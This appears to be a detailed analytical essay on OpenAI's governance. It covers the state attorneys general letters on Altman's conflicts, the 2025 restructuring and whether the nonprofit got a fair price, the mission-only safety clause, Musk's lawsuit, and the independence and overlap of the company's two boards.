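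The state officials wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that reviews companies' disclosures before they sell shares to the public. Six Republican attorneys general had signed the letter when the Journal reported it, and Reuters counted ten by 12 May, from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's documents before its initial public offering (IPO). They also wanted more information about his dismissal and how OpenAI controls his conflicts of interest.

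The attorneys general argued that state pension funds could lose money if Altman favoured his other companies, because OpenAI would be so large that index funds would have to buy its shares soon after a listing. They also pointed out that his interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", because he had no direct equity. This is the same problem as in the $100 million example, and the criticism is sound whether or not the accusation of self-dealing is true.

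Politics may have influenced both letters. Comer had supported Musk's work for the federal government, and Musk's critics say he and other competitors are trying to turn officials against OpenAI. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump, so the dispute was not simply partisan. The two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, those of California and Delaware, were not among the ten who signed.

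Neither inquiry seems to have produced a public finding. The SEC declined to comment on the letter. The *OpenAI Report Card* would be expected to publicise any outcome, but in October 2026 it still listed both inquiries without one.

The IPO may reveal more than the letters have. OpenAI had filed confidentially with the SEC by June 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the process to bring more scrutiny to its related-party transactions. A public filing would have to describe the significant ones, including the insiders' interests and the amounts. It would not necessarily include the board minutes, the competing offers or the advice Altman gave before he left the room.

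## How OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was approved

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board had to decide how much control over the company, and how large a share of its future profits, the charity should give up so that the company could raise money more easily. Investors and employees would gain most of what the charity conceded. The board was supposed to bargain hard with them, but it also oversaw a company that depended on their money and work. This conflict was harder to avoid than the one over OpenAI's possible investment in Helion, where Sam Altman could leave the decision to people with no stake in fusion power.

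Deadlines weakened the charity's position. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it reportedly promised investors that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* A later funding round, led by SoftBank, required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explains. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring failed. A seller who has to close by a fixed date usually gets a worse price, and OpenAI accepted these dates before the charity had settled its terms.

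Altman was both the company's chief executive and a director of the nonprofit. He owned no OpenAI shares, so he did not stand to gain from the deal as a shareholder. But the first plan would have ended the nonprofit board's control of the company. That board had dismissed him in November 2023, and a chief executive has a private interest in being harder to dismiss.

### From the first plan to the final terms

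OpenAI published its first plan on 27 December 2024. A new PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it, and would hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's future stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then seeking money.

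The next month, a consortium led by Elon Musk's company xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer. DW reported that the nonprofit's chairman, Bret Taylor, later testified about it. Musk was a competitor and may have wanted to obstruct the restructuring as much as to buy the assets, but his offer was more than three times the reported value of the charity's stake.

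OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off hostile bids, according to Fortune (2025). Nonprofit control can therefore help a company's managers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of critics, points out that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their control would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

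On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general who supervise it, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Many opponents celebrated, but SoftBank's finance chief told investors that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", as Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts. SoftBank had reason for this view, because the new plan still removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC).

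In a 15 May letter to Bonta defending the revised plan, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist critical of the restructuring, says this contradicts a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than was on offer. Both accounts could be true, since some investors can decline a round that others are eager to join. But if the round was oversubscribed, the old structure had not yet stopped OpenAI from raising the money it sought.

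The company also needed the consent of Microsoft, its largest shareholder. By September 2025 the "painful negotiations" with Microsoft were nearly over, and OpenAI said the nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in equity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). The restructuring closed on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

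| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors; can block some decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, directors balance the two | Directors balance the two, except on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's share | About 2%, by 2023 reports, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |
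| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |

### Who bargained for the nonprofit

Taylor spoke for the nonprofit throughout. In 2024 he promised that it would receive "full value" for its stake in any restructuring (Fortune, 2024), and he said the board was consulting "independent financial and legal advisors" (Pakistan Today). OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs, and Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley.

An adviser to OpenAI as a whole could serve the charity well against Microsoft, because the charity and the company both wanted Microsoft to take less. But removing the profit caps benefited the company's other investors and its employees at the charity's expense, so on that question the charity needed advisers who worked for it alone. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers.

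There is little public evidence of who negotiated these terms. The lawyers' letter of May 2025 called the plan "the product of careful consideration by the Board of the Nonprofit". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made the state's consent depend on the nonprofit board's approval, but did not require a separate committee of disinterested directors or mention any recusal. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company, signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. His signature shows how little separated the two organisations, though it does not mean that he negotiated the price.

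Altman's recusal would have been the obvious first step. OpenAI has described his recusals from deals with Helion and Reddit but has not given a comparable account of the restructuring. Even if he recused himself from every discussion, the other directors would have depended on his executives for the forecasts that determined the value of the charity's rights.

Some other directors also had ties to the parties. Fidji Simo sat on the board while it pursued the restructuring, and then became an OpenAI executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann as a director after the crisis of November 2023, and had objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. It would have been better if Microsoft, one of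 the main counterparties, had not helped choose the people it would bargain with, though Desmond-Hellmann owed it no loyalty for the suggestion. Several directors also ran businesses that dealt with OpenAI, and those dealings matter more for whether the directors count as independent.

### What the attorneys general secured

A charity's beneficiaries cannot bargain for themselves, so the attorneys general became a second set of negotiators for the mission. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She wanted the mission to come before the company's financial interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and get fair treatment in both money and access to technology. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, she and Bonta warned OpenAI's board that the charitable mission required safe deployment and that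 they would enforce it.

California's memorandum also promoted the state's own interests. It cites thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and commits OpenAI to keeping both headquarters in California. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had privately suggested the company might leave, although Altman said he had told Bonta it would not threaten to do so. The charity's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and most of them gain nothing from the location of its offices, though a state official may reasonably want to keep a large employer.

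The central condition gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group, as well as the power to remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, which would be impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for any director the shareholders removed.

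The larger weakness is that most of the people who use this power are also subject to it. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director also sat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers.

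OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or corporate governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more of the Class N shares that carry the power to appoint directors. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote in director elections, with an exception for some Class B shares, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that would especially harm the Foundation as holder of the Class N shares.

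These approvals protect the Foundation's control but do not cover most of the business, including the budget, large chip contracts, product prices and political lobbying. OpenAI Group's directors decide such matters, and if the Foundation dislikes the results, its main remedy is to replace the directors.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The memorandum does not give the state a veto, so an attorney general who opposed a proposal would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to drop it.

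All of this assumes that the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, but the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give them up. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would continue after a stock-market listing, when new shareholders may push for a more ordinary structure.

### The mission-only clause

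Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, including stockholders' returns. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The same rule applies to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release.

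In the earlier example of a three-month delay for safety testing that would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary PBC could count the lost sales as a reason to release the model on time. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the stockholders' loss and must ask whether delaying the release or keeping to the schedule would do more to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity.

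Money can still influence the decision indirectly. A director might argue that $1 billion in sales would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, so the clause seems to allow them, and they may be correct. But a director who mainly wanted to protect the share price could make the same arguments, and it would be hard to prove the director's motive.

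The clause's scope is also uncertain because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026. A decision to release a model clearly qualifies, and a contract with the Pentagon might. Lobbying against a safety law might count as ordinary business, even though it could affect safety more than a single model release.

Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's old company, its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" in every decision. The new clause is therefore much narrower than the rule it replaced, though much stronger than ordinary public benefit corporation law.

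The clause is also easier to enforce than the ordinary balancing duty. Only stockholders can sue over that duty, and Obsolete reports that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public benefit. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the conditions it accepted, and can act against Foundation directors who keep OpenAI Group directors in office after those directors have put profit before safety. To do so, they would first have to learn how the decision was made.

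### Whether the nonprofit received a fair price

The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps in return for a much larger share of OpenAI's ordinary value. Whether that was a good exchange depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

As a simplified example, suppose investors would have reached their caps once OpenAI was worth $3 trillion, and the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of the value up to that point and everything beyond it. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the old terms would give the nonprofit $20 billion, while a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. At $5 trillion, the old terms would give it $2.06 trillion, and the 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. The two would be worth the same at a valuation just under $4 trillion. With the same percentages but a different cap point, the old terms would still become better for the nonprofit once OpenAI's value exceeded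 that point by about a third.

The $3 trillion figure is hypothetical, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. The example also leaves out the warrant, which could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached $5 trillion, according to a report cited in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Future share sales, however, would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake. The result still fits the purpose of the caps, which were meant for the unlikely case that OpenAI became so valuable that a few investors might otherwise own a large part of the world's wealth.

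Altman argued that the profit caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete replied that caps cost investors nothing unless OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors would hardly have fought to remove them unless they thought that was a real possibility. This is a good argument that the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps had value, but it doesn't establish how much. Investors may also have disliked the caps because they made the shares harder to sell.

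The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He compares the outcome to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to half the money. He thinks the nonprofit's control should have entitled it to between 20% and 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. But the Foundation kept the power to appoint directors, so it should not also have received the full price of giving up control.

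Independent valuation was the best available answer to this dispute. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, in which Not For Private Gain organiser Tyler Whitmer discussed the deal, says that the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to confirm that the deal was fair. Delaware's announcement says only that Jennings hired Moelis to analyse the transaction, and does not give Moelis's valuation or conclusion. California's memorandum relies on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told the state. The reviews make a grossly unfair price less likely, but outsiders cannot check the assumptions about OpenAI's growth, on which any valuation almost entirely depends.

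David Schizer, the former law school dean, testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. In his opinion, the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, without adequately evaluating what it received in return. He also questioned whether either deal was fair to the nonprofit. Here too, his opinions depended on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. The Mendocino Voice reports that he estimated his fees by then at between $300,000 and $375,000, and that he had never testified as an expert before.

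Randall Jackson, cross-examining Schizer for the defence, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

The $200 billion is relevant to whether the mission has enough funding, and it is far more than the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025. But it mostly reflects the rise in OpenAI's value, and a charity can have plenty of money after selling an asset for too little. Schizer's criticism would be stronger if he had shown that the board ignored a better offer or failed to value the caps. OpenAI could weaken the criticism by publishing the valuation its directors used.

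According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft stood to benefit slightly more than the nonprofit if OpenAI became profitable, but Nadella said this was fair because Microsoft had taken large risks early on. He added that Microsoft's claim on profits would have been even larger in an ordinary company. Early investors deserve a return for their risk, but they bought their stakes knowing that the returns were capped.

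### Whether the restructuring served the mission

A fair price would not be enough if the restructuring made the charity less able to pursue its purpose. According to California Insider, Taylor testified that the mission was "still front-and-center" and that the new company could attract a wider range of investors, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission". His argument is serious if safe artificial general intelligence requires a leading developer with a public mission and staying in the lead requires hundreds of billions of dollars.

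Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. But later investors had lower caps than the first ones and were buying at far higher valuations, so the old structure probably discouraged some of them, though OpenAI raised enormous sums under it.

*Not For Private Gain* argues that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission, but calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan. It attributes most of the improvement to the mission-only clause and the Foundation's approval rights over safety. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, said the outcome was better than he had expected. He acknowledged the problem of overlapping boards, but noted that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

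The critics are less convincing when they treat the warrant as simply good for the charity and argue that it should have been larger. Not For Private Gain itself acknowledges that a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years would bring the Foundation a great deal of money for good causes, so its directors might favour speed where caution would be safer for the public. The directors would not profit personally, but a larger warrant would strengthen this incentive. The 26% stake creates a weaker incentive of the same kind, with no deadline.

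Obsolete suggested instead creating an entirely separate nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to campaign for binding limits on advanced AI. Its directors could criticise OpenAI without running it, but they would lose the power to stop a dangerous release, and the nonprofit would still own OpenAI shares until it sold them. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the Foundation's directors would ever use their power against the company.

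### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit might have produced a court ruling on some of these questions. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and unwind the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

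The trial never fully examined whether the terms of the 2025 restructuring were fair. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had told her the restructuring would not be a focus. After Schizer testified about it, OpenAI wanted the jury to hear the attorneys general's conclusions as well, and the judge complained that "we're in mud" (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury also found that the claims against Microsoft were filed too late.

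The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk filed the case in August 2024. He argued that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only when Microsoft made its 2023 investment. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the dates depended on disputed facts.

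The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was whether Musk had sued in time, and did not decide whether anybody had breached a charitable trust. They must have rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued, but that does not show that his underlying claims were false. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt therefore went too far when he called the verdict "a substantive one" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk also overstated his position when he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, since no court has found that.

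Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase in the trial court over his antitrust claims. If he won the appeal on the time limit alone, the appeals court would probably send the charitable trust claim back for a decision on its merits. The attorneys general do not have to wait for that decision, because their power to enforce OpenAI's commitments does not depend on when Musk filed his lawsuit.

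## Which OpenAI directors count as independent

The attorneys general can enforce a commitment that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors will be independent. How much this protects the mission depends on who decides whether a director is independent, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General leaves that decision to OpenAI Group's own board.

### What the California agreement requires

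Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and OpenAI Group's board must determine that they have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment".

Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI Group to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director. Paragraph 21 requires directors on both boards to take annual training meant to keep private interests out of their decisions.

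Paragraph 15 is worded strictly, because many business ties *could* compromise a director's judgment. Delaware's section 144 covers only ties that would reasonably be expected to do so. But the memorandum sets no dollar threshold, and it does not require OpenAI Group's board to publish its findings or submit them to the Foundation for review. A lenient board could therefore find almost any outside director independent. The attorney general could take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but would probably have to show that the board had not made an honest judgment, which is much harder than showing that a stricter board would have decided differently.

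The independence requirement does not apply to the Foundation's board. The memorandum also has no equivalent of OpenAI's 2019 limit on directors with financial stakes. Listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, so if OpenAI Group lists on a stock market, people who sit on both boards could acquire stakes in it as ordinary pay.

### The directors one by one

In October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom made up OpenAI Group's board. The table shows whether each of them passes two tests of independence. Directors pass the narrow test if they have no job at OpenAI. To pass the strict test, they must also have no material business tie to OpenAI or its market.

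Most of the interests in the table come from Not For Private Gain (2026), whose authors opposed the restructuring and have an obvious reason to look for conflicts. But few of the ties are obscure. Several directors run well-known companies, and OpenAI's website profiles two of those companies as customers.

| Director | Main role | Boards | Known outside interests | Passes narrow test? | Passes strict test? |
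|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra; chairs both OpenAI boards | Both | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Both | Stakes in suppliers and partners | No | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Both | Quora's Poe is a major customer; reported Cerebras shares | Yes | No |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Both | His firm is a partner in an AI data-centre fund | Yes | Doubtful |
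| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Both | Nubank is a customer | Yes | Doubtful |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Both | BNY is a customer | Yes | Doubtful |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Both | None on the critics' list | Yes | Apparently |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Both | None on the critics' list | Yes | Apparently |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Both | None on the critics' list | Yes | Apparently |
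| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation only | His university received a grant from OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes | Probably |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Foundation only | Former OpenAI employee | Yes | Probably |

Eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors are independent under the narrow test. Under the strict test, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman seem to pass, while Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo fail. An independent majority requires five directors, so at least two of Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince would also have to pass.

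OpenAI's public descriptions match the narrow result. *Our structure*, in a version from before the 2026 appointments, calls every Foundation director except Altman independent. The 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists eight of nine directors as independent. The tax form uses the Internal Revenue Service's definition and is a poor guide to commercial ties. Its question about business with insiders' companies covers only those in which insiders own more than 35%, so it can miss a director who runs a large OpenAI customer but owns a smaller share.

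Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15 because most of its directors have business ties. Those ties are a good reason to ask questions, but they do not establish a breach, since the memorandum lets the board decide whether a director is independent. OpenAI would be in breach if the board had never made those findings, or had treated "not an employee" as the whole test. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether either happened.

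#### Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo

Taylor's tie matters most because he chairs both OpenAI boards. Sierra, the start-up he runs, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Sierra would gain if OpenAI charged it less or gave it early access to a better model, and would lose if OpenAI launched a competing product. Taylor can leave the room when the directors discuss a contract with Sierra, but he can't easily avoid every discussion of prices, new models and business customers, because these topics take up much of an AI company's board meetings.

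Taylor's interest in Sierra can conflict with the interests of OpenAI's investors. Sierra is an OpenAI customer, so he would rather OpenAI charged less, while OpenAI's stockholders would usually rather it charged more. He could therefore fail a strict independence test and still negotiate hard against Microsoft.

D'Angelo has run Quora throughout his time on the board, and the conflict over its chatbot service, Poe, dates from 2023. The *OpenAI Report Card* says he also owns part of Cerebras, which has a chip contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, and cites evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. The size of the stake is not public. If it is a tiny part of his wealth, it may be immaterial, as Altman's much-discussed Cerebras stake may be.

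The holding would matter more because D'Angelo, according to Inside Philanthropy, also sits on the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee considered halting a model that ran on Cerebras hardware, he would have a financial interest in the decision, like Baird, the invented director with a stake in a chip supplier. His interest through Poe is harder to predict, because Poe also sells access to other companies' models and might lose little from a delay at OpenAI.

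#### Adebayo Ogunlesi

Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Not For Private Gain lists this as a tie to OpenAI's market but does not identify a contract between the fund and OpenAI. Without such a contract, he could be disinterested in most of OpenAI's purchases. But data centres are worth more when AI companies keep buying computing power, and OpenAI is one of the largest buyers. A decision by OpenAI to slow down could therefore affect his business even if the fund never dealt with OpenAI.

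#### David Vélez and Robin Vince

OpenAI appointed two bankers, Vélez and Vince, to both of its boards on 21 July 2026. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Vince runs BNY, which holds securities for other institutions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing. Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI "serves more businesses and people around the world". Both run the kind of large business that OpenAI wants to sell to, which makes them useful to OpenAI but also creates a possible conflict of interest.

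Whether a customer relationship is material depends largely on its size. For comparison, the New York Stock Exchange does not count a director who is an executive of another company as independent if annual payments between that company and the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. Under this rule, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would reach the limit at $4 million, which a company built on OpenAI's models could easily spend.

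OpenAI has not published what Nubank, BNY, Sierra or Quora pays it, but Vélez and Vince would probably qualify as independent under a test like the exchange's. With Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, they would make five independent directors, a bare majority. Before the two bankers joined, OpenAI Group had seven directors and needed four to be independent, so it would have had to count Ogunlesi as one of them.

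If OpenAI Group listed its shares on a stock exchange, it might not have to follow the exchange's rule that a majority of directors be independent. The exchanges exempt companies in which one owner has more than half the votes for directors, and OpenAI Group would probably qualify because the Foundation can appoint its whole board. In that case, the requirement for an independent majority would still come mainly from the California memorandum.

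#### Directors' pay and weaker ties

The 2024 tax form reports that OpenAI's outside directors worked about five hours a week and several received $140,000 for the year. The money came from related organisations, so the business the directors were supposed to oversee was probably paying them. Such payments are common in corporate groups, and the sum is trivial for someone like Ogunlesi.

The form also lists a $950,000 research grant to Carnegie Mellon, where Kolter teaches. He joined the board during 2024, and the form does not show whether the grant came before or after he joined, or which researchers received it. The grant is small for a large university, and this tie seems much weaker than those of the directors who run companies that buy from OpenAI. Paragraph 15 does not cover Kolter because he does not sit on OpenAI Group's board.

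Two other people whom the form lists as outside directors have left. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's management within about a year of becoming a director. Larry Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement of November 2023, resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, not because of a business conflict at OpenAI.

#### Who makes the findings

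The directors decide on one another's independence. If Taylor recused himself while the rest of OpenAI Group's board considered Sierra, five of the eight remaining directors (Altman, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) would have business ties of their own. A director who expects colleagues to excuse his company's contract has a reason to excuse theirs. There is no evidence that OpenAI's directors have traded such favours, but because of this danger, federal tax rules disqualify directors who approve each other's deals.

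A strict test of independence would also make the three committees harder to staff. If OpenAI Group excluded all the doubtful cases, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman could serve on the committees. The same three people would oversee the accounts, set Altman's pay and choose candidates for the board. They could do this, but it would be a lot of work for part-time directors, which gives the board another reason to prefer a generous definition.

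### Nine people on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and be a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. He became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14.

OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that an existing director would give up a seat at OpenAI Group. It instead appointed someone new, Christiano, which left nine people serving on both boards rather than eight. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. A critic could argue that a new appointee does not count because paragraph 14 refers to a "current" Foundation director, but Christiano was a current director when the deadline arrived.

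#### A decision on which the two boards differ

The Foundation and OpenAI Group have the same mission, but they can want different things. Suppose the Foundation asks OpenAI Group for 50 engineers and computing power, together worth $200 million a year, to search for new medicines. OpenAI Group would rather use them to improve a product.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, without charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree, the Foundation's board has the final say. With its original 26% stake, the Foundation would bear $52 million of the $200 million cost through its shares, and the other stockholders would bear $148 million.

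The request is not about safety or security, so the mission-only clause does not apply. The nine dual directors must weigh the stockholders' loss when they vote at OpenAI Group and disregard it when they vote at the Foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* in 1983 that sitting on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary does not reduce a director's duty to either.

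| | OpenAI Group's board | Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 9 | 11 |
| Votes needed at a full meeting | 5 | 6 |
| Directors with a duty to both organisations | 9 | 9 |
| Directors without a dual duty | None | Kolter and Christiano |

If OpenAI Group's board refused the request, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the nine dual directors to overrule it. Those four might have voted against the request as directors of OpenAI Group, but they could properly change their votes because the Foundation would be deciding a different question. More likely, though, the nine would agree on a compromise, perhaps 15 engineers, before either board met. Both boards would then approve it, and outsiders would see no sign that the Foundation had wanted more.

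The Foundation could instead let Kolter and Christiano decide as a committee. They are the only directors who serve on the Foundation's board alone, and section 144 requires at least two disinterested directors. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation had only Kolter. It is uncertain whether a Delaware court would treat a seat on both boards as a conflict under section 144, since most of the directors who hold both seats have no personal stake in the outcome. A separate committee would be sensible either way, but the memorandum does not require one.

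Kolter and Christiano would also need advice from people who do not work for OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff or their own lawyers, the two directors might have to rely on OpenAI Group's employees to estimate how much the request would cost the company.

The Foundation's most powerful remedy, replacing OpenAI Group's entire board, has the same difficulty. Six Foundation directors would have to agree to it, and every director except Kolter and Christiano would be voting on their own removal.

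### Whether the boards should overlap

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to "avoid fragmented governance" and make the mission and commercial success advance together. *Built to benefit everyone*, the post in which Taylor announced the restructuring, also emphasises that both organisations have the same mission. On this view, two separate boards could spend their time arguing over their shared mission.

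Shared directors are also likely to know more about the company. Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and a board that meets only as a charity's board could again learn of major decisions late. A Foundation director who also sits on OpenAI Group's board hears about new models and large contracts when the company's other directors do. In an emergency, the same people can act for both organisations without waiting for one board to brief the other.

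However, a director can be well informed without having a vote at OpenAI Group. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and to receive the information its board regularly gets. Other Foundation directors could have the same rights. Speed is also less important because the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, such as a change of mission or a sale of the company, are seldom urgent.

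A better argument for overlap is that it involves people who know the Foundation's mission well from the start in decisions about the budget, the product plans and most contracts, which OpenAI Group's board controls. If none of the Foundation's directors sat on that board, its members might care mostly about stockholders, and the Foundation could only replace them afterwards. But two or three of the Foundation's 11 directors could fill this role, rather than nine, while the others kept some distance from the company.

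The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports one critic's concern that shared leadership and financial dependence tie the Foundation too closely to the company. The article adds that earlier agreements to convert nonprofits deliberately avoided such ties. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to control the company and so has to stay more involved than a charity that has sold its business.

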